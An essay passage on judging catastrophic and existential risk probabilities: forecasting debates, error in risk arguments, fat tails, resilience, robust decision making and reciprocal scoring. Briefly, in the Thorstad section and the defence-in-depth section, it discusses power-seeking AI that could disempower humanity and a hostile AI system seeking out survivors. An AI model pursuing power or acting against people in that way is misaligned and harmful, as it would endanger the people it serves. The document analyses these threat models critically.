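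*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers didn't have a large set of trials either. Risk managers often have to use rough probabilities that experts derive from qualitative evidence, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options.

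Narayanan and Kapoor give a political answer. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and they don't discuss possible underestimates because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates. Someone who accepts this burden of proof can oppose a ban on open models without claiming to know that the risk is low.

The rule is reasonable for a permanent ban that rests on little evidence, but it seems less reasonable in a fast-moving emergency. In the first weeks of an epidemic, a government may have to quarantine travellers before anyone knows how deadly the disease is, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it should. If any reasonable disagreement could block a restriction, governments could act only after the most useful time had passed. So the rule has to account for how much freedom a measure takes away and for how long, and then the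 size of the risk matters again.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A claim that a risk is tiny is also hard to justify, because the analysis behind it may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is about one in a million.

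The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

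The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists calculated that it had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

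The physicists' argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and Moon under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger.

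Physicists have sometimes suggested far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. It's hard to see how anyone could be confident enough in the argument behind such a number for the number to mean much.

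Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings offered several in their published safety analysis. They argued that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If that was wrong, dangerous black holes would still need to shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they couldn't do. And if that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues found the combination much stronger than any single argument, although they still wanted more work on the chance of error.

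The possibility of error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It also affects estimates in between, which matters for AI. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a critic is 90% sure that the argument is worthless. Even if the critic thinks there would be no risk in that case, they should still put the overall risk at 1%. To put it at one in a million, they would have to be 99.999% sure that the argument was worthless.

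Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 10% was a guess, so there is no reason to start from it. They also point out that no model can supply the probability that it is wrong. Both points are fair. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know the chance of the colliders causing disaster if the safety arguments failed. Because such arguments could be wrong, a confident claim of near-zero risk needs strong support, but nobody can calculate the risk itself when every input is a guess.

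### A correct probability can still mislead

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has a different objection. He thinks even an accurate probability can leave out what people most need to know, which is how bad the event would be. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) applies this to pandemics, whose death tolls have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the harm. Adding the Black Death to a list of epidemics greatly raises the average death toll, while even the tallest person alive would barely change the average height of a crowd.

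Statisticians often describe a fat tail with a number called the tail index, α. If events above some large threshold K follow this pattern, then for any x larger than K

P(loss > x) = P(loss > K) × (K ÷ x)^α.

A lower α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average loss is infinite, and the average of past losses never stabilizes, however many cases there are. Taleb and colleagues put α below 1 for pandemics.

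A later paper, *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023), splits the expected loss from events above a threshold K into two parts: K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, and the extra loss beyond K, which can be much larger. Suppose forecasters agree that there's a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. The first part is 10,000 expected deaths. If the toll can't exceed a world population of eight billion, the total is about 20,000 when the tail exponent α is 2, 100,000 when α is 1 and 1.8 million when α is 0.5. Forecasters who agree on the probability could therefore differ by a factor of 90 on the expected deaths.

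Taleb and his co-authors still want policymakers to study the shape of the distribution's tail and prepare for extremes they can't forecast, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest seas they can expect. They also think uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as a passenger who is unsure about the pilot's skill should get off the plane while it's still on the ground. If something could threaten survival and spread through a whole system, they demand evidence that it is harmless before people accept it.

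Taleb and his co-authors distrust single forecasts much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but reach nearly the opposite policy. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who would restrict an activity, and Taleb's group put it on people who would impose a systemic risk. Statistics can't settle which is right, because the two sides start from different views of what to do when the risk is unknown.

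### Tetlock's reply

Taleb and colleagues also called superforecasting a "masquerade", because they thought it used tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that this was never the aim. American intelligence agencies had sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' judgements about near-term events. Organisers chose questions that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of resolving as yes. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the average Brier scores of Tetlock's programme were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups.

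Tetlock and colleagues describe the benefit as a better trade-off between missed events and false alarms. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who want to catch half of the events that happen must accept false alarms for 31% of the events that don't, compared with 16% for superforecasters. Someone else still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and a person as worried about catastrophe as Taleb can choose to accept many.

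They concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. They hoped that studies of forecasts about existential risk would help find that point.

Tetlock and colleagues also question where Taleb would stop applying precaution. His group accept that some risk claims are frivolous and limit their advice to fat-tailed, systemic risks. Tetlock and colleagues argue that this limit isn't enough, since a vocal group can invent a worst-case story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who takes some of these stories seriously and dismisses others is already making rough judgements of probability, and it would be better to make them openly and try to improve them.

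In their 2023 response, Taleb and colleagues stood by the mathematics and asked for evidence that better probabilities help decision-makers. They doubted that changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and his co-authors used an example more favourable to forecasting, asking what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

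Taleb and Tetlock tried to work this out together in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). They agreed that yes-or-no predictions capture most real exposures poorly, and that hedging with bets on such predictions could be disastrous. Tetlock's side now takes the paper to show that their approaches are complementary, while Taleb insists it shows the opposite.

Taleb is right that the probability of crossing a threshold is a poor guide to the harm beyond it. This is a serious problem for forecasts of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, or of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. It matters much less for extinction, because the death toll can't be any larger, so the probability is most of what a decision-maker wants to know. But Tetlock's methods have the least evidence behind them when the forecast is about extinction.

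### Are the published estimates too high?

Some critics argue that the estimates are mostly too high, as well as unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Election results would eventually expose a similar bias among election forecasters, but people who forecast extinction get hardly any evidence that could correct theirs.

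They also blame the logarithmic score, whose penalty is unlimited when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. They argue that uncertain forecasters will protect themselves by reporting the upper end of their range. This argument is less convincing. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million. Reporting the mean, about 5%, gives the best score on average. That is also the right number for calculating expected losses, so the scoring rule hasn't introduced a bias.

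When people estimate many risks and rank them, the risks they happen to overestimate tend to rise to the top. The blogger titotal simulates this effect in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed. In the simulation, a researcher assesses 100 threats, and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction. The median overestimate for the top-ranked threat is a factor of 60,000.

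The huge figure comes mainly from the assumed size of the errors. In a set of 100 random errors, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. If each standard deviation is a factor of 100, the largest error is a factor of about 100,000. If each is a factor of 10, the typical overestimate could be no more than a factor of about 300. The model also assumes that errors are independent and that the researcher does nothing to correct for the effect of ranking. titotal acknowledges how uncertain the result is, and thinks that threats such as bioterrorism and nuclear attack deserve attention even if extinction is very unlikely. Ranking still tends to inflate the top estimate, which is a good reason to be suspicious of whichever risk comes top, especially if there's little evidence about it.

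The philosopher David Thorstad examines the arguments behind particular estimates. In *Blog update* (2023), he summarises a series of posts called "Exaggerating the risks", which covers Ord's estimate for climate change and a report by Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. He thinks the published probabilities are much higher than the evidence supports. He still accepts expected value maximisation, which weighs probabilities against stakes, and even sympathises with the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh a certain smaller one.

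Thorstad argues that Ord gave too little support for his estimate of existential risk from climate change. Using a long report by the researcher John Halstead, he goes through crop failure, heat stress, sea level rise, tipping points and runaway warming, and argues that large estimates of the near-term risk have no credible scientific basis. According to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted the report, in which Halstead puts the chance of climate change killing everyone very near zero. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord had warned readers his numbers were meant to give only the right order of magnitude. Thorstad's objection still applies, because he thinks the order of magnitude is wrong.

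On AI, Thorstad challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring power, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of this thesis, in which the systems would pursue power in a way that disempowers humanity, rather than power just being useful to them. He examines the leading defences of the thesis and finds that none of them establishes a version that strong.

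Thorstad's criticism can establish more about climate change than about AI. Climate scientists have physical theories and records of past climates, so they can check each proposed route to extinction and find positive evidence that it's very unlikely. With AI, he can only remove a reason for thinking that the risk is high. If he's right, forecasters who relied on that reason should lower their estimates, but how far depends on how high they would put the risk without it, and no one has a theory for calculating that.

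Thorstad also disputes the value of reducing existential risk in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) and related work. One of the mistakes he describes is ignoring the risks of later centuries. If humanity faces a one in six risk every century, it can expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing this century's risk would raise that to six. The extra century is worth a great deal, but far less than the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation, which requires humanity to survive for an extremely long time afterward. Anyone who claims both that the risk is very high now and that reducing it has astronomical value also has to predict that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

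## The case for resilience and for policies that work across many futures

A government that distrusts every published probability of catastrophe still has to decide how to protect people. It could put less effort into predicting what will go wrong and more into preparing to cope when something does.

In "Anticipation Versus Resilience", a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning certain drugs. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. His example is a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases.

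Wildavsky preferred resilience because the future is so uncertain. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he pointed out that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have. A society that tries to guard against all of them will spend much of its money on dangers that never come, and will have less left to respond with when something it overlooked does happen.

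He also thought that heavy safety rules would drive out small organisations, and that the large ones left would all respond to a surprise in the same way, probably too late. For energy, he recommended developing several sources so that no single failure could do too much harm, and guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous problems. He opposed banning nuclear power but would have limited it if it had been about to dominate the industry.

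Bostrom argues for prevention by counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Wildavsky objected to this kind of argument. If even one person's preference counts forever, he wrote, it has infinite value, and people alive today lose out. He thought each generation should leave the next one richer and more capable, and trust it to choose its own protections. But this assumes there will be a next generation, which people who worry about existential risk doubt.

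As Short explained in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, he wanted to rely mostly on resilience, because preventive measures could do more harm than good. These conditions justify anticipation for asteroids but usually not for new technologies.

He also made an exception for disasters too big to recover from. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from. They saw no comfortable way to do this, because people could either ignore some dangers and risk an avoidable disaster, or use up their resources on endless imaginable ones. Existential risks fall under this exception, so Wildavsky's general case for resilience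 applies less to them than it first seems to.

### Reducing harm without knowing the odds

Disaster researchers have a saying that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. An earthquake in an empty desert kills nobody. In an introduction to the field for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke describes an earthquake that strikes a village. The earthquake is the hazard. The villagers' exposure comes from living in an earthquake zone, and their vulnerability from badly built houses and the lack of a warning system. Their experience of disasters and their useful tools give them some capacity to respond. Cooke counts the response as a separate factor, since relief efforts can make things better or worse.

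Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply a shorter version to human extinction:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Cooke warns against plugging numbers into formulas like this, partly because the factors overlap. But the formula shows that people can reduce a risk by reducing any one factor. Although nobody can stop an earthquake or say which year it will come, the villagers can strengthen their houses and build a second granary so that the collapse of the first doesn't cause a famine.

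This approach is most useful when several hazards would cause harm through the same weakness. A huge volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war could each darken the sky and ruin harvests. Liu and colleagues list the lack of investment in alternative food sources as one of humanity's vulnerabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these three disasters this century are 0.1%, 0.001% and 1%, for a total of about 1.1%. If alternative foods would save the same number of lives in each case, their value depends only on the total. An asteroid estimate that was ten times too low would barely change that total. A government would still need a rough idea of the total to know whether the foods were worth their price.

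People created many of the other vulnerabilities on the list. Security flaws in widely used computer chips leave digital infrastructure around the world open to the same attack. Farmers in many countries grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered crop disease could do enormous damage. A company can fix a flaw in its chips without estimating who might attack or when. Liu and colleagues add that past civilisations have often declined slowly, and that small shocks can destabilise a fragile society. Researchers who look only for a single spectacular cause may therefore miss much of the danger.

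Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, also object to asking whether a hazard could kill everyone on its own. One of their examples is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or volcanic eruption stopped this work for a long time, the planet would warm very quickly on top of the first disaster, even though the cooling might not look like a catastrophic threat by itself. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world. That is a better question, but it requires a harder forecast, which has to estimate how the hazards and weaknesses interact.

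Efforts to reduce vulnerability can also backfire. In Cooke's summary of "normal accidents" theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that major accidents are inevitable in complex systems with little slack. One malfunction can set off or hide another before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow recommends adding buffers and delays, which engineers can do without listing every possible accident. But extra safety devices also make a system more complex, and managers who feel protected sometimes run it faster.

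Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, would judge disaster policy by the harm it avoids. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), she told a conference in June 2026 that bad things are going to happen, and that success means 4,000 people dying instead of 100,000. To credit a policy with preventing the other 96,000 deaths, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it, which is a kind of conditional forecast about the past. The standard is sensible for hurricane preparation, because researchers can compare places that prepared with places that didn't, but they can't make that comparison for a catastrophe without precedent.

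### Testing a policy against many futures

Governments can't prepare for everything, so they still have to choose what to prepare for. Robust decision making is a method for choosing when people don't trust the probabilities or can't agree on them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it, and Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*.

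The RAND researchers start with a policy, whereas analysts traditionally predict the future first and then look for the best policy for it. The researchers simulate how the policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions about things like economic growth or rainfall. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with them, and run the simulations again. Finally they compare the remaining policies and look for one that does reasonably well in most futures and fails least badly in the others. Often this is a policy that changes when certain signs appear, much like a trigger commitment.

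In *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change*, Lempert and Groves (2010) tested the long-term plan of a Southern California water agency. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local aquifer. The agency could learn this without knowing how likely the combination was, and then look for affordable measures that would help if it occurred.

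The analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future. Suppose a government can afford either a stockpile of influenza vaccine or general measures against epidemics, such as better ventilation and protective equipment, but not both. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, including both the price of the chosen defence and the damage from disease.

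| Future | Probability | Cost with vaccine | Cost with general measures | Regret, vaccine | Regret, general measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epidemic | 70% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Influenza | 25% | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| New pathogen | 5% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | | **8.2** | **12.3** | | |
| **Maximum regret** | | | | **60** | **20** |

The vaccine has the lower expected cost, because a new pathogen is unlikely. But if one does appear, the government will have spent its money on the wrong defence and will be 60 billion dollars worse off. With the general measures, it can't be more than 20 billion dollars worse off. A government that wants the smallest maximum regret would therefore choose the general measures, without using the probability column.

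The government can also work backwards from the costs. If the relative odds of the first two futures stay the same, the general measures have the lower expected cost once the chance of a new pathogen is above about 11%. The government then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below that figure. If all its experts give estimates between 1% and 5%, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the estimates run from 5% to 20%, a better forecast could be worth paying for.

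### Resilience as a policy for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction probabilities to justify restrictions on AI, and propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and change how they work.

They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which includes protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports, building technical expertise in government, and strengthening existing defences against cyberattacks and disease. They draw on the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who describe resilience as a tool for limiting harm after it occurs. Both resilience and legal liability, the best-known tool of this kind, require survivors who can recover or sue.

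Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few trusted organisations. If only a handful of companies could offer these models, many people would depend on the same systems, and one flaw could affect all of them. Wildavsky had a similar worry about a society with only a few large organisations.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong. Incident reporting easily meets this standard, but it's less clear that their opposition to restrictions does. If AI spreads gradually, companies and governments can find its faults while the damage is still small. But if a dangerous system spread within months, they might have no time to learn from small failures, and they would have given up the option of restricting it earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't require a probability of extinction,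 but it does require their forecast about the speed of change to be roughly right.

### Where resilience runs out

Nobody can recover from extinction. Liu and colleagues accept that for a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, people can only deal with the hazard itself.

Wildavsky argued, partly from history, that society has become safer even though people keep introducing new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that governments helped lower death rates by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. The historical argument is even weaker for existential risk because, as with the cosmic-ray argument about colliders, only survivors can examine the record.

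Learning by trial and error also requires errors to stay small. Wildavsky thought the parts of a system have to take risks and sometimes fail so that the whole can adapt. When a restaurant fails, for example, other restaurants can learn from it. But a laboratory that accidentally releases a contagious virus can harm people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Short points out that backup systems help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the system they support.

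In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) thought good risk management needs both anticipation, for familiar technologies whose failures aren't catastrophic, and a general capacity to respond, for unfamiliar ones. The difficult case is a technology that is unfamiliar and could also be catastrophic, because people may be unable either to foresee how it will fail or to recover afterwards. Many researchers worry about engineered pathogens and advanced AI for this reason.

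Most practical preparations also assume a list of hazards. A stockpile of masks helps against a disease that spreads through the air. An isolated island could protect people from a pandemic, but they would need a different food supply if the sky went dark. The size of a food reserve depends on how long planners expect the darkness to last. Planners need to identify the hazards and have some idea of how bad each could be, but they don't need a probability for each one.

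Wildavsky's alternative was to build up general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that people can use for any purpose. This reduces the need for a list of possible threats, but people need time to turn general resources into something useful. A rich country with excellent laboratories still needs months to develop and manufacture a new vaccine, and a fast enough pandemic wouldn't leave that much time.

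Robust decision making has a similar problem, because someone has to choose which futures to simulate. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth future to the epidemic table, an unusually deadly influenza that would cost 150 billion dollars with the vaccine and 250 billion with the general measures. The maximum regret of the general measures rises to 100 billion, and the vaccine becomes the better choice, though nobody has said how likely this influenza is. A minister who refuses to include it because it is too far-fetched is judging how likely it is.

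The choice of which futures to consider matters even more when extinction is possible. If only one of two policies would prevent extinction in some future, the regret from choosing the other is so large that it settles the decision, however unlikely that future is. If neither policy would prevent it, both have zero regret, so that future has no effect on the decision.

Expected value calculations have a similar weakness. Cremer and Kemp describe a thought experiment in which a con man claims to be a wizard and promises an astronomical number of happy days in exchange for someone's wallet. The promised reward is so large that the trade looks worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. They suggest ignoring risks below a threshold of plausibility. The same rule would help with regret, but someone still has to judge which risks fall below the threshold.

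RAND's researchers can fairly reply that testing a policy against thousands of futures is better than planning for only one. People who would never agree on a future's exact probability may still agree that it is worth testing, or that its probability is below 11%. The method still needs judgements about what is likely, but they can be much rougher than the ones an expected value calculation needs.

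### Prevention, response and resilience together

Most catastrophes would not kill everyone at once, which gives people several chances to prevent extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the route to extinction into steps. A catastrophe starts, it grows until it is global, and it kills everyone. Prevention aims to stop the first step, response the second and resilience the third. (They use "resilience" more narrowly than Wildavsky, who would have included most of what they call response.) The probability of extinction is then

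P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global | starts) × P(kills everyone | becomes global).

Suppose the three probabilities on the right are 20%, 10% and 1%, so the chance of extinction is 0.02%. Halving any one of them would reduce that chance to 0.01%, so a government that can choose which one to halve should pick the cheapest. It can make this comparison without knowing whether the 0.02% is correct. The same absolute reduction can also matter much more in one layer than in another. Cutting the first probability by half a percentage point, from 20% to 19.5%, removes a fortieth of the risk, while cutting the last by the same amount, from 1% to 0.5%, removes half.

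The layers of defense differ in how much foresight they require. Screening DNA orders depends on knowing which sequences are dangerous, while hospitals and disease monitoring help with many outbreaks that nobody predicted. Refuges and alternative foods could save some people even from a hazard nobody has thought of, provided it causes a kind of damage the designers planned for.

Estimating each layer separately can greatly understate the chance that all of them fail. Suppose each of the three layers normally fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then fail together 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance of a war that destroys all three at once, the total is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A government that built more hospitals without reducing the chance of such a war would leave most of the risk in place.

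The best balance between the layers also depends on the hazard. A pandemic might never reach some remote islands, so it could be unlikely to kill everyone, and refuges might lower that chance further. A hostile AI system that looked for survivors would be much harder to hide from, so shelters might make almost no difference. Someone who thinks AI is the largest risk therefore has a reason to spend mostly on prevention, while someone more worried about nuclear war or natural pandemics has a reason to spend more on food, hospitals and refuges.

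## The case for early warning and commitments made in advance

Refuges and food reserves limit the damage from a catastrophe, but most people would rather prevent it. Some researchers think governments and companies can do this without forecasting decades ahead, by watching for signs that a danger is getting closer and deciding beforehand what to do when a sign appears.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that the accuracy of long-range forecasts may fall quickly towards chance. They expect the most useful forecasters to be those who look a few years ahead and keep revising their estimates, since such forecasters did best in earlier tournaments. They suggest thinking of humanity's survival as a series of five- or ten-year problems.

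In some economic models, policymakers can replace long-range forecasts with short-range ones at an acceptable cost, as long as they can change course when new information arrives. A city can do this with a sea wall by raising it a little every decade. Changing course is harder with some technologies, because nobody can withdraw the instructions for making a pathogen once they are public.

### How far ahead to look

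A forecast for next month is probably more accurate than one for 2050, but it leaves little time to act. Karger and colleagues therefore multiply a forecast's accuracy by the value of the warning time it gives. For a forecast that looks t years ahead, they propose

usefulness = d^√t × (log₁₀ √(1 + t) + 0.1).

The first term is the share of short-range accuracy that remains, and a lower d means that accuracy fades faster. The second term grows with warning time, quickly at first and then slowly. They guess that d is 0.75 when forecasters have to wait for the event to learn how well they did, and 0.9 when they get feedback within days. The formula then gives these values:

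| Years ahead | Usefulness if d = 0.75 | Usefulness if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Usefulness peaks at about 6 years in the first case and about 25 in the second. Nobody has measured d for existential risks, and the three researchers offer the curves as hypotheses for tournaments to test.

The second term also averages over very different safeguards. A government can close airports within days, so even a short warning of an epidemic could help, but a two-year warning comes too late for a vaccine factory that takes five years to build. Anyone choosing a forecasting horizon needs to know which safeguard the forecast is for.

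### Testing the estimate of lives saved

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock claim that better forecasts would save an enormous number of lives in expectation, even if they improved planning only one to five years ahead. They imagine a policymaker who faces a 10% chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity by 2100. An ordinary expert recommends a policy that lowers the chance to 8%. Better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy rankings then each multiply this reduction of 2 percentage points:

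2 × 1.3 × 1.1 × 1.25 × 1.2 ≈ 4.3 percentage points.

The risk falls to 5.7% instead of 8%. With a billion lives at stake, the extra reduction of 2.3 percentage points saves 23 million lives in expectation.

They admit that the effect sizes are guesswork. If each of the four improvements were half as large, the benefit would be about 10 million lives. If badly chosen questions, a failure they mention, cut the benefit by 30% instead of raising it by 10%, it would be about 7 million. The largest assumption may be that the expert's policy removes a fifth of the risk before the tournament adds anything. If the policy removed only 0.1 percentage points, the tournament would add about 1.1 million lives. On the other hand, extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a billion lives is a low figure.

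The calculation also assumes that a better policy exists and that the policymaker adopts it. It has no time horizon, so it can't show that one to five years of foresight would be enough.

Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, a tournament that cost tens of millions of dollars could still be a good investment. But this reasoning, like Bostrom's calculation, would justify almost anything that slightly reduces the chance of extinction. A tournament that wrongly reassured policymakers could also do harm on the same scale.

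### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to give people a reason to work hard now on a forecast that nobody can check until 2100. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts, say, how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The organisers pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

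Participants may all settle on a convenient number. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie can answer 0 without work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Any shared answer is stable, because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize.

Now suppose Anna always does the serious modelling. Bob and Charlie know somebody will, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer. If the prize is worth the work, they should do the modelling too. This is why the organisers need forecasters with a reputation for care.

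In the paper's more general model, each forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which depends on the prize. Each has an independent estimate of the truth that is as likely to be too high as too low. A forecaster's own estimate is then also the best available guess of the others' average, so reporting it honestly serves both aims. A bigger prize makes it worth working harder for a more precise estimate.

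### When everyone makes the same mistake

Honest reporting stops being the best strategy if a forecaster discovers that everyone else is wrong in the same direction. Suppose they all rely on a model whose answers are too low by an amount b. If nobody notices, the teams agree with each other and everyone scores well. If one forecaster notices but expects the others not to, the best answer under the same model is

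forecast = uncorrected estimate + b × α ÷ (α + π).

If this forecaster cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the forecast corrects only a quarter of the error. A bigger prize, which was supposed to encourage effort, reduces the correction further.

Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. This helps with scattered facts, but much less with a mistaken assumption that everyone shares, because teammates' chances of noticing the mistake aren't independent. Whoever spots it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

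They ran two studies. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. One group could win prizes for matching the real outcomes, another could win prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third got no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes.

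The panel members were competing to predict the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this makes the experiment closer to proxy scoring, in which a good estimate stands in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. Two teams forecasting extinction would have only each other's forecasts to match. The experiment also covered less than a month, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

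In the other study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid and how much various policies would reduce the toll. The organisers told them to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately. Otherwise, forecasters might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

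The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. These errors couldn't reduce the prize, because it depended only on the other team's forecasts.

The policy rankings could be right even if the totals were too low. Later research also found that banning only large gatherings did relatively little, but it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only about 15%.

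The XPT also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The best fifth may have better judgement, but people who assume that others think as they do will also predict a group badly if their own views are unusual.

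### Choosing what to watch for

Early warning also requires someone to decide which signs matter. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and adds nearer events that would change its estimated probability. Each branch shows the new estimate if an event happens or doesn't. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to human extinction from AI by 2100, using 75 questions drawn from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters.

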